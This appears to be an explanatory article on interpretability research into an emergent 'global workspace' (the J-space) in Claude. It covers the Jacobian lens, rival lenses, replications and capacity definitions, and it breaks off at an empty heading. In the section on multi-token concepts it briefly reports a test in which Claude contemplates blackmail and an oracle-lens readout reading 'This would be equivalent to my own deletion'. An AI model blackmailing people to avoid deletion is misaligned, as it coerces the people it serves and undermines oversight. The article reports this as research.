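# Emergent workspaces in large language models and how to test for them

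## What a workspace inside a language model would be

In a large language model, a workspace would be a small set of internal representations that many parts of the model can write to and read from. The model would depend on them to report its own states and to reason flexibly. The term comes from a neuroscientific theory of how the brain shares information among its specialised systems. Engineers do not build a workspace into an ordinary language model, but Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that training produced one in Claude, Anthropic's family of models. They call their candidate the J-space. Anthropic released the paper in July 2026 together with *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which contains invited responses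 from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, from Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study AI consciousness, and from Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. All of them took the finding seriously, but they differed over how closely the J-space resembles a workspace.

### How a transformer moves information

Claude and nearly all competing models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then keeps one vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which every layer updates. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) uses Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, as a comparison case. Pythia-2.8B keeps 2,560 numbers at each position and updates them in 32 successive layers.

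Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: at the word "it", say, a head may give a high weight to an earlier noun and copy something about that noun forward. Heads can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network) works on one position at a time and computes something new from what is already there. Neither kind of component overwrites the vector. Each multiplies the current vector by its own weights, which is all that "reading" means here, and adds its result back in. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets this out formally; in simplified notation, the update at layer $\ell$ is

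$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta h_{\text{attention}}^{(\ell)} + \Delta h_{\text{MLP}}^{(\ell)}$$

so the vector $h$ at any depth is the starting vector plus the sum of everything that earlier components have added. Layers have no other channel between them. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by one fixed matrix, the unembedding, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. A final step turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. One such run through all the layers is a forward pass.

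In an example from Nanda, a model completes the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". At the position of "Jordan", an attention head has brought in the fact that the previous token was "Michael". MLP blocks, working much like a database, use the two names together as a key and add what the model has stored about Michael Jordan, including basketball and Chicago. The text has not mentioned sport yet. Attention heads retrieve the relevant item only later, at "of". Most of the information added at "Jordan" therefore goes unused in this sentence, though any later component could have used it.

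Interpretability researchers describe these vectors in terms of feature directions. Each feature direction stands for one concept or property, and the more strongly the concept is present at some position, the further the vector extends in that direction. Gurnee and colleagues list some that earlier work has found, including parts of speech, the length of a line in characters, the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation and the recognition of being in an evaluation. A model handles far more than 2,560 concepts, and a space of 2,560 dimensions has room for only 2,560 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are almost at right angles. These seldom interfere much, since any one passage involves few concepts. This packing is called superposition, and it makes the vector harder to interpret because individual numbers rarely mean anything by themselves. One remedy is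 a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation (the vector at one position and layer) as a sum of a few of them. In these terms, a workspace would be a privileged subset of a model's feature directions.

### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988, drawing on the blackboard systems of early artificial intelligence, in which separate programs shared results through a common store. On his account, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work fast, in parallel and largely cut off from one another. Their outputs compete for entry to a shared workspace because it can hold very little at once. The workspace sends whatever enters it to all the processors, and any of them can act on it. In *A Case for AI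 Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) call entry to the workspace "uptake" and the sending of its contents to the processors "broadcast".

Inattentional blindness is the textbook example. People who watch a film of a ball game and count one team's passes often fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. The workspace explanation in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) is that the instruction to count passes dominates the competition for entry, so information about the gorilla never reaches the other processors and the viewer cannot report it.

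Dehaene, Naccache and the molecular neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed an anatomical basis for the theory. Their "global neuronal workspace" is a network of neurons with long axons, densest in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. The network amplifies one representation, sustains it and shares it across the cortex. In their version, a representation enters the workspace suddenly, which they call ignition. The broadcast also reaches the processors that produce speech, so experimenters treat a person's ability to report a stimulus as the main sign that it entered the workspace.

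This proposal concerns where information goes and which systems can act on it, so one can ask whether a machine satisfies it. Whether a system has access to information in this sense is a separate question from whether it has subjective experience, as the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1995, and only access is at issue here.

A transformer does not fit parts of global workspace theory well. Butlin and colleagues list four conditions for the theory: specialised modules that run in parallel, a bottleneck of limited capacity, broadcast to all the modules, and selection that depends on what the workspace already holds. A transformer has no obviously separate modules. The brain also sustains a broadcast through loops, with later areas feeding back to earlier ones, whereas a forward pass runs only from earlier layers to later ones. Gurnee and colleagues accept both points and do not claim that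 Claude has the full architecture. That seems reasonable, since researchers dispute the modular account even for human brains, but the claim that Claude has a workspace then has to rest on another definition of the term.

### Eight properties

The definition they use is a list. Five of the properties are functional, which is to say that they concern what the representations do:

- Verbal report: if a user asks the model to think of a sport and then name it, the sport it names is the one in the workspace, and exchanging that content for another sport changes the answer.
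- Directed modulation: instructions can put content there. A model that copies out a sentence about a painting, with instructions to concentrate on citrus fruits meanwhile, should have fruit in its workspace although no fruit appears in the text it writes.
- Internal reasoning: the workspace carries the unstated steps of a problem. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model needs the concept of a spider, which occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer.
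- Flexible generalisation: many different operations can take the same representation as input. One representation of France should serve for questions about its capital, its language and its continent.
- Selectivity: most of the model's work does without the workspace. Continuing a Spanish passage in Spanish depends on the language of the passage, but it is routine, and it should go on undisturbed if someone replaces "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace.

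Verbal report is weaker evidence than the other four. Gurnee and colleagues found their candidate workspace, the J-space, with the Jacobian lens, a method that picks out the directions at each layer that, on average, make the model more likely to say a given word now or later. The search therefore had some link to report built in, and if the J-space had failed the test of verbal report, the obvious conclusion would have been that the method did not work. The method did not guarantee that the same directions would also carry the hidden steps of a calculation, or that the model could still write fluently without them.

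The remaining three properties are structural. First, the candidate should act as a workspace only in a middle band of layers, after the model has processed its input and before it selects an output token. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the authors place this band between about 38% and 92% of the depth. Second, the candidate should have limited capacity, holding perhaps tens of concepts at a time and leaving out most of the model's features. Third, the weights of other components should connect to it more broadly than to other directions. Limited capacity and broad connection come directly from the neuroscience. The band of layers is an adaptation, since the brain has no layers in this sense. The authors treat depth as one of a transformer's two stand-ins for time, along with the sequence of tokens, so they expect something like perception in the early layers, the workspace in the middle and motor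 output at the end.

Selectivity and limited capacity are easy to confuse. A workspace is selective if only some tasks depend on it, and it has limited capacity if it can hold only a little at one moment. A set of representations could hold very little and still be involved in everything the model does.

*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026), which appeared six months before the J-space paper, gives a stricter list of six markers. One is a selection process that commits some contents to the workspace and keeps the rest from having comparable influence. Another is persistence, which means content stays available through distractions until new evidence revises it. A set of directions could satisfy all eight properties above without such a selection process, and Gurnee and colleagues say they have not found the mechanism that lets a representation into the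 workspace.

### Why access alone proves nothing

Every later layer has access to everything that earlier components wrote to the residual stream. If access were the test, all of the model's bookkeeping would count as workspace content, including the number of characters in the current line. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* met this difficulty when it scored GPT and Claude on their presumed architecture. It rated them "partial" for global availability, because the residual stream provides it in a minimal sense, and "weak" for limited capacity, because nothing in a transformer's design caps how many items it can share at once. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), David Chalmers had already raised the possibility that a system with enough capacity might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without needing a special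 workspace.

The architecture alone cannot settle whether a transformer has a workspace, though, because components do not respond to everything they can access. A component's weights respond strongly to some directions in the residual stream and map others almost to zero, so two equally strong directions can be read by very different sets of components. An architecture diagram would not show this difference or a limit on capacity, because both lie in the trained weights. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) accordingly treats the J-space as a partial answer to the worry that transformers lack a bottleneck, but notes that the result covers only a single forward pass.

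To show that a language model has a workspace, we need to show that a few representations are used by more parts of the model than the rest, and that they serve functions that the rest do not. Both claims are harder to establish than they sound, first because information can be available in a model without the model using it.

Researchers often check what an activation contains by fitting a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from it. A successful probe shows only that the information is available. For example, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) fitted a probe to the final-layer residual stream on trials where a model had given the wrong answer, with about fifty candidates to choose from. In one condition, the probe recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. The right answer was therefore available just before the unembedding, the only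 step after the final layer, but it did not determine the output.

Probes can also miss representations that affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects, using both probes and patching, in which the experimenter copies an activation from one run into another and observes the effect. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that cover the objects flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those tokens, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. SAEs do not solve this problem because, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points out, a dictionary may reconstruct activations well from features that people find easy to interpret and still not show which features the model's behaviour depends on.

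Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the J-space paper, compares an unused representation to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The natural test is therefore to edit the representation and see whether the model's answer changes to match. If replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the model's answer from eight legs to six, the representation affected the answer.

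Even that falls short of a workspace. Other directions in the residual stream may represent the same concept and could have driven the answer just as well, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge about their own first editing experiments. To call the J-space privileged, they need to compare edits of equal size to the same concept, one inside the candidate set and one outside it. In a network with a purpose-built workspace, editing the broadcast alters the only route between modules. But a candidate that shares the residual stream with all other computation may leave redundant routes open, as *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) observes, so an edit that fails to change the answer does not prove that the representation is unused.

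It also matters what the answer changes to. Wang and Reid looked for J-space-like representations mainly in Mamba models, which carry information from token to token in a recurrent state instead of using attention. They could often read the unstated intermediate concept in a two-step question, but had more trouble redirecting the answer by editing that concept. In one of their examples, the edit replaces the hidden step, Brazil, with Mexico, so a model that reasons from the edited concept should answer "Spanish". On questions of this type, their edits often made the model output the edited concept itself, the equivalent of answering "Mexico". Such an edit pushes a word towards the output but gives no evidence that any later step used the concept as input. Answering "six" to the spider question is therefore much stronger evidence for a workspace than answering "ant".

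Even if the J-space passes all of this, Butlin and colleagues would distinguish three possible conclusions, each stronger than the one before. A model might have a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. It might have a privileged stream, in which those representations are linked by shared mechanisms that control what enters the stream and what effects it has. Or it might have a workspace in the theory's full sense, with modules and broadcast to all of them. To illustrate a mere set, they describe a model where some representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, and neither group has much influence on the other. Each group would pass an editing test on its own tasks. They do not offer this example as a realistic possibility. They judge that the paper strongly supports a privileged set and gives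 suggestive but inconclusive signs of a stream.

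## How the Jacobian lens finds candidate directions

At the last layer of a transformer, the unembedding matrix gives the direction for each token. It has one row per token, and the model scores a token by comparing its row with the final vector. The middle layers have no such matrix. Later layers will still transform the residual stream, so the direction for "spider" halfway through the model may be very different from the direction for "spider" at the end. To find directions in the middle layers, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces all the later layers with one matrix that approximates their average effect.

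### From a small change to a list of words

The derivation in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts with a single prompt. Take the residual stream vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and change it by a tiny amount $\delta$. The remaining layers carry the change forward. Because attention heads move information to later positions, it shifts the final vector at position $t$ and also at each later position $t'$. If $\delta$ is small enough, the shift is very nearly proportional to it:

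$$\delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The matrix on the right is the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much the $i$-th number of the final vector changes per unit change in the $j$-th number of the middle vector. Pythia-2.8B has 2,560 numbers per position, so its matrix would have about 6.6 million entries.

One Jacobian describes one pair of positions in one prompt, so call it $D_p(t,t')$ for prompt $p$. Gurnee and colleagues average over all source positions, all positions from the source onwards, and 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

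$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{p,\ t,\ t'\ge t}\ D_p(t,t')$$

Each prompt is 128 tokens long and so contains 8,256 such pairs, which makes more than eight million Jacobians in all. Computing them one by one is unnecessary because a backward pass, the procedure that supplies gradients during training, yields one row of the matrix already summed over all the later positions. Each prompt therefore requires as many backward passes as the residual stream has dimensions.

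To read an activation $h$, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the steps that the model itself applies after its last layer. These are a normalisation, which rescales the vector, then the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and finally the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h)\big)$$

The lens ranks the whole vocabulary, and researchers usually inspect the top few entries. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token. Ignoring normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with $h$. The J-lens vector for "spider" is thus the direction at layer $\ell$ in which a small change most increases, on average, the model's tendency to say "spider" now or later. The J-space consists of the activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, with positive weights.

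The lens averages Jacobians over many contexts because a single Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to name a concept with the way one context happens to use it. Suppose an activation contains the concept of a spider. In a question about legs, slightly strengthening that concept makes "eight" more likely. In a sentence about webs, it might make "silk" more likely. These effects differ from prompt to prompt, but in a great many contexts strengthening the concept also makes the word "spider" slightly more likely at some point. Averaging keeps this shared effect and dilutes the ones specific to each context.

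### A two-dimensional example

Imagine a model with only two numbers in its residual stream and two tokens in its vocabulary, "spider" and "eight". Let $W_U$ be the identity matrix, so that the first number of the final vector is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "eight". At some middle layer the activation is $h = (0, 1)$. The later layers have these Jacobians in two different contexts:

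$$J_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

In both contexts the later layers move the second number into first place, which gives "spider" a score of 1. Each context then adds an effect of its own. Context A could be a question about legs, where $h$ also raises "eight" by 0.8. In context B, perhaps a sentence in which a number would be out of place, $h$ lowers "eight" by the same amount. Without the normalisation, the results are

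$$J_A h = (1,\ 0.8) \qquad J_B h = (1,\ -0.8) \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(J_A + J_B)\,h = (1,\ 0)$$

With the Jacobian from context A alone, the scores are mixed, and the softmax gives 55% "spider" and 45% "eight". The averaged Jacobian gives "spider" a positive score and "eight" a score of zero. An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies $W_U$ directly to $h$. It returns $(0, 1)$, or "eight", because it treats the middle layer as if it already used the final layer's coordinates. The J-lens vectors are the rows of the averaged matrix, $(0, 1)$ for "spider" and $(1, 0)$ for "eight", so $h$ lies exactly along the vector for "spider".

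The scores cancel completely only because the two contexts are equally common. If nine contexts in ten were like A, the average score for "eight" would be 0.64. An association that holds in most of the corpus therefore remains after averaging, so a J-lens vector can include some of the concepts that usually go with its word.

### What the average favours

An average of many matrices need not behave like any one of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this objection and illustrate it on four open models by plotting the mean Jacobian against the individual ones. They then work out which directions an average will favour. For any direction $v$ of length one, the size of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

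$$\|J_\ell\,v\| = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v)$$

The magnitude $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect that a push along $v$ has on the final vectors. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau(v)$ measures how steady that effect remains from one later token to the next, and the context coherence $\rho_c(v)$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both coherences run from 0 to 1. In the example above, the direction $(0, 1)$ has a magnitude of 1.28 and a context coherence of 0.78. Its lag coherence is 1 because there is only one position. The product of the three values is 1, which is the length of the averaged response.

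The J-lens therefore favours concepts whose effects are large, lasting and uniform. A document's topic influences later tokens steadily, whereas the type of word that comes next changes constantly, so its effects mostly average out. In the four open models, J-lens directions scored consistently higher on these measures than random directions did. Ostrow and colleagues also propose variants of the lens for effects that fluctuate from token to token. Instead of weighting later positions equally, these variants use a weighting that rises and falls at a chosen rate.

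Because of this preference, the lens can miss directions that the model uses. Suppose a direction raised "eight" by 0.8 in half of all contexts, lowered it by 0.8 in the other half, and did nothing else. The effects would cancel out and the lens would not detect the direction, even though the model used it every time. A concept can therefore be missing from a J-lens readout either because the activation does not contain it or because the model handles it differently in different contexts.

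### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, is equivalent to setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix. Because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, this approximation is fair near the end of the model and worse in earlier layers. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the Hugging Face platform, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers that the tutorial examines, the logit lens gives tentative continuations such as "been" and "not". It shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, then words for body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replace it at the top.

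Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) had already found the logit lens brittle in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. So they trained a translator for each layer, a matrix and a constant vector, to decode the activation into a prediction over the vocabulary. This tuned lens predicted the output better and more reliably than the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

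Training a lens to match the model's output makes it worse at showing intermediate steps. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a two-hop prompt has the hidden step "Mars" and the answer "red". The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increases. The logit lens also finds "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below L58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows "red" from L38 onwards, though "Mars" may still appear lower in its ranking, behind guesses at the output. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens hardly uses the activation. Its matrix is close to the identity there, and its advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant vector, which is the same for every input.

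Both methods replace the later layers with a linear map, so it is not obvious why a Jacobian should avoid this fault. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, attributes the difference to correlation. When "basketball" is active in a middle layer, the final layers tend to contain many related concepts that the model has computed by then, and a fitted map attributes all of these to the basketball direction. The Jacobian measures only what a slight increase in "basketball" would change, and Nanda argues that so small a change does not trigger the further processing. This seems only partly right, because if the model is already retrieving a sport's rules in response to a prompt, a small increase in "basketball" will affect that computation too. Averaging over unrelated prompts is needed to dilute such effects, as it did in the two-dimensional example.

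A theorem makes the puzzle sharper. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, apply a result by the statistician Charles Stein to a function $f$ that maps the activation $h$ to the average of the present and future final vectors. If $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_f(h)\big] = \text{Cov}\big(f(h),h\big)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of an ordinary least-squares regression. Under these conditions the J-lens would be equivalent to a regression and would probably share some of the tuned lens's faults. However, Ostrow and colleagues point out that real activations are far from Gaussian, because a few of their values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The output also depends on the rest of the context, and a regression, unlike the Jacobian, attributes to $h$ the effects of whatever usually accompanies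 it elsewhere in the prompt. The theorem is more useful for showing where the J-lens should fail. Yan and colleagues measured the errors due to curvature and to non-Gaussian activations in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that both were larger in layers further from the output. This could explain why J-lens readouts are mostly noise in early layers.

### How the three lenses compare

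Because it is easy to pick single prompts that favour a lens, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts, covering two-hop facts, associations, multilingual questions, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry and typos. Each prompt requires a known concept that appears neither in the input nor as the predicted output. They applied each lens at one chosen position and checked whether the concept was among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. They combined the results for many values of $k$ into a single score, which would be 1 for a lens that always ranked the concept first.

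The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-hop facts and associations and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In both of those sets, the chosen position was a punctuation mark or a line break, where the next token carries little information about the content, so a lens that shows likely outputs is unlikely to find the concept. The score probably understates the J-lens's lead over the logit lens because it counts a concept found at any layer. As Nanda notes, a concept often remains present in late layers, where the logit lens works well, and finding it in an earlier layer does not raise the score.

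A lens can also display the right word without finding the direction that the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by removing each lens's direction for the hidden concept and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. On two-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Coordinate swaps, which exchange the strengths of two concepts' vectors, also changed the answer more often with J-lens vectors in all three sizes of Claude.

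The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, behind even the logit lens in most layers. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, since they did not design the lens to predict the output. Poor prediction alone is not evidence that the lens works, because a lens that returned random words would also predict badly. Together with the other two results, however, it shows that the directions that best predicted the output were not the ones that best revealed the hidden steps or most affected the answer.

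The comparison has held up only partly in another model. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B before Anthropic published its paper. They wrote new versions of the prompt sets and reproduced the results for multilingual prompts and typos. They also count associations as a success despite poor scores, because relevant words ranked much higher than others. They could not reproduce the results for poetry and arithmetic, and think their own errors or a weaker model may be the reason.

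### How much the recipe matters

The formula for $J_\ell$ leaves several choices open. Gurnee and colleagues varied them on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and performance changed little. A J-lens fitted on as few as 10 prompts beat both rival lenses, and going up to 1,000 brought only modest gains. Using fewer prompts saves computation, which rises in proportion to their number. Nanda's team used 25 prompts for its main replication. It also fitted a lens to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters, using only four prompts and about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

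The formula's target is the final layer, but the default lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the one before it. The last block seems to specialise in adjusting next-token probabilities, and including it can add noise to the readouts. Another variant holds the attention pattern fixed while computing the gradients. A small change in an activation normally alters both what attention heads copy and which positions they copy from, and freezing the pattern removes the second effect. This sometimes gave directions with a larger causal effect, so the J-lens does not depend on shifts of attention to find directions that matter.

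The contribution of later positions is less clear. One can restrict the average to effects on the same position ($t' = t$) or on later ones ($t' > t$). From Anthropic's figures, Nanda concludes that a lens built from same-position effects scores only mildly better than the logit lens, and that the remaining gain comes from future tokens. This fits his basketball example, in which the fact is of little use for the next word but useful later. Yan and colleagues found less of a difference on Qwen3-8B. The hidden concept reached the top ten at an average of 18.7 combinations of layer and position with the full lens, 17.1 with same-position effects alone, and 15.0 without same-position effects. The two studies used different models and scores, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but the Qwen result makes it doubtful that future tokens explain the lens's success everywhere.

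The average can also be improved. Yan and colleagues noticed that a small minority of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians, and that the rest may add mainly noise. When they kept only the largest 20% of pairs, the average count rose from 18.7 to 22.1, although two-hop questions did not benefit. Keeping only 1% made the lens worse than the original. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses for eight models, the R-lens keeps the averaging but changes the rules for computing gradients in the backward pass. The J-lens is evidently one of several workable estimates, so when it fails to find a concept, the cause may be an inaccurate estimate.

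### Concepts longer than one token

All these variants have one vector for each token, so they can name only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. In a test where Claude contemplates blackmail, the J-lens shows only the fragments "black" and "ext". Adding or averaging the vectors of the parts does not solve this, because "black hole" and "hole black" would then have the same vector (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*).

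A J-lens readout therefore depends partly on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase. Nanda's team found tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" in the readouts for puns, crossword clues and lines of verse, where the model had not yet identified what kind of text it was reading. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar representations, but a single-token lens could not show them.

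Gurnee and colleagues offer two extensions. The template lens starts with a list of roughly 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude writes short passages that lead up to it and stop just before it would appear. The researchers average the model's activations at the ends of these passages to obtain $\mu_w$, subtract the average $\mu$ for all the other words, and correct for the directions in which activations vary a great deal anyway:

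$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The result is the direction that best separates contexts where the model is about to say $w$ from contexts where it is not. On the blackmail test, this lens returns "blackmail". When the researchers asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and swapped the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not produce this change. Across 126 prompts, the J-lens got sharply worse as the hidden concept grew from one token to four, while the template lens stayed roughly level.

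However, the template lens is correlational and has some of the tuned lens's faults. It sometimes gives the answer prematurely in early layers, and a few words rank near the top of its readouts regardless of the subject. Someone also has to choose its vocabulary in advance, which is impractical for longer phrases.

The oracle lens removes that last restriction but requires considerable compute. One auxiliary model learns to convert any phrase into a template-like vector. A second, the oracle, takes an activation and proposes phrases, and reinforcement learning rewards it when a positive combination of their vectors reconstructs much of the activation. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the trained oracle accounted for 31% of the variance after a correction like the one above. Where the J-lens had found "black", the oracle produced phrases such as "expose his affair and". At punctuation and line breaks,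 its phrases often comment on the situation instead of continuing the text. In the blackmail transcript, for example, it produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion" at the timestamp of an email announcing the AI system's deletion. The model's own continuations from the same positions contained no such comments.

Gong, Huang and Wang propose Concept Lens, a method that needs less computation. When a prompt describes a black hole without naming it and asks for the term "event horizon", for example, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens gives such fragments to the model together with the prompt, and the model completes them into candidate phrases. It then measures how the model represents each candidate in a neutral text and compares the result with the original activation. Across five open models and 2,400 prompts, this method placed the right phrase in its top ten 36.6%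 of the time with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, against 21.7% for the template lens. The template lens did worse mostly because its fixed list contained only a quarter of the targets. When Gong and colleagues supplied the right phrase as a candidate, the template lens ranked it in the top ten for 67.5% to 80.8% of prompts, depending on the model.

These figures need caution because the model sees the prompt when it proposes candidates and may infer the phrase from the text instead of the activation. Given the prompt and the correct first token, it completed the phrase 89.9% of the time. The scoring step partly guards against this. With the candidates held fixed, replacing the activation with one from a matched prompt shifted the ranking towards the other prompt's concept.

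### The circularity objection

The J-lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's output, so the model's ability to report their contents is unsurprising. Gurnee and colleagues concede that some relationship between the lens and verbal report should exist "by construction". How serious this circularity is depends on what else the construction guarantees.

The definition guarantees only an average effect on the matching word. Adding some of the "spider" vector should make "spider" more likely, but it need not lead the model to work out how many legs the animal has. A vector that only made its own word more likely would fit the definition but be useless as a step in reasoning. The definition also does not guarantee directed modulation or selectivity.

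Evidence of broadcast is harder to interpret because, as Ostrow and colleagues showed, the lens favours effects that last over many tokens and are similar across contexts. It therefore tends to select directions that resemble a broadcast signal, which may partly explain any finding that J-lens vectors influence the output more widely than random directions do. A fair test has to measure something that the averaging did not select for, such as whether the same edit gives the right new answer to several different questions. The J-space's small share of the activation's variance is less open to this objection, because Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by the average can account for any amount of variance. They take no position on whether the lens has found a workspace.

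The J-space is verbal because of how the lens is built. The lens has one vector per token, so it can return only tokens, even if the model's parts also share other information. Finding words in the J-space is therefore no evidence that a language model's workspace is made of words, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the workspace may include more than the J-space.

The best check on circularity is to find the same structure by other means. The logit lens uses no Jacobians and recovers much of the same content, but like the J-lens, it depends on the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues ran a more independent check on sums with several steps, where the J-lens shows each intermediate result in its own range of layers. They repeated the analysis without the lens, using concept vectors computed from average differences between activations, and found the same ranges. Nanda considers this significant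 corroboration, because an error peculiar to the J-lens would not have carried over to the second method.

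## How much the candidate workspace holds at once

Global workspace theory requires a workspace to hold only a little at a time. The J-space does not obviously meet this condition, because the J-lens supplies a vector for every token in the vocabulary, and there are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream. In the middle layers, these vectors span most or all of the residual stream, so a workspace containing every weighted sum of them would include nearly every activation. The J-space is smaller only because its definition limits how many of the vectors can be active at once.

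### A union of cones

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space at each layer as the set of activations that are weighted sums of $k$ J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. They call the choice of $k$ "somewhat arbitrary" and usually set it no higher than 25. For each set of $k$ vectors, such sums form a cone, a region that widens outwards from the origin between the vectors. The J-space is all of these cones together.

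A union of cones is not a linear subspace. A subspace contains the sum of any two of its members, but adding two activations that each use a different set of 25 J-lens vectors can give one that needs 50. The definition matches the usual account of superposition, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also writes with nonnegative weights. On this view, the J-lens vectors are the feature directions that have single-token names.

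The distance from an activation $x$ to the J-space $\mathcal{F}$ is the distance to the nearest point in it:

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(x) = \min_{y \in \mathcal{F}} \|x - y\|$$

That nearest point is the J-space component of $x$, and whatever remains is the non-J-space component.

The paper's formal appendix defines the J-space inconsistently. The verbal definition uses cones, which allow only nonnegative weights, but the formula uses the span of each selection of vectors, which also allows negative weights. For three unit vectors 120° apart in a plane, with $k = 1$, the cones are three rays and the spans are three complete lines. A unit activation that points directly away from the vector for "spider" lies on that vector's line, so its distance to the spans is 0, but its distance to the nearest ray, 60° away, is 0.87. The formula would place this activation, which discourages "spider", entirely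 inside the J-space, while the verbal definition would leave most of it outside. The paper's capacity measurements follow the verbal definition, since they use nonnegative weights. The J-space in this example also depends heavily on $k$, because at $k = 2$ the three cones become wedges that together fill the whole plane.

The appendix proposes a way to compare two candidate workspaces, $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{G}$, such as one from the J-lens and one from a lens with a larger vocabulary. It averages over the activations that the model actually produces:

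$$\Delta(\mathcal{F}, \mathcal{G}) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\big[(d_{\mathcal{F}}(x) - d_{\mathcal{G}}(x))^2\big]}$$

Two candidates can be close on this measure even if they share no vectors. This is a weakness when both capture little of the activations. If each reproduces at most a tenth of every activation's squared length, both distances lie between about 95% and 100% of the activation's length, so the candidates will look alike whatever they contain.

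### Finding the active vectors

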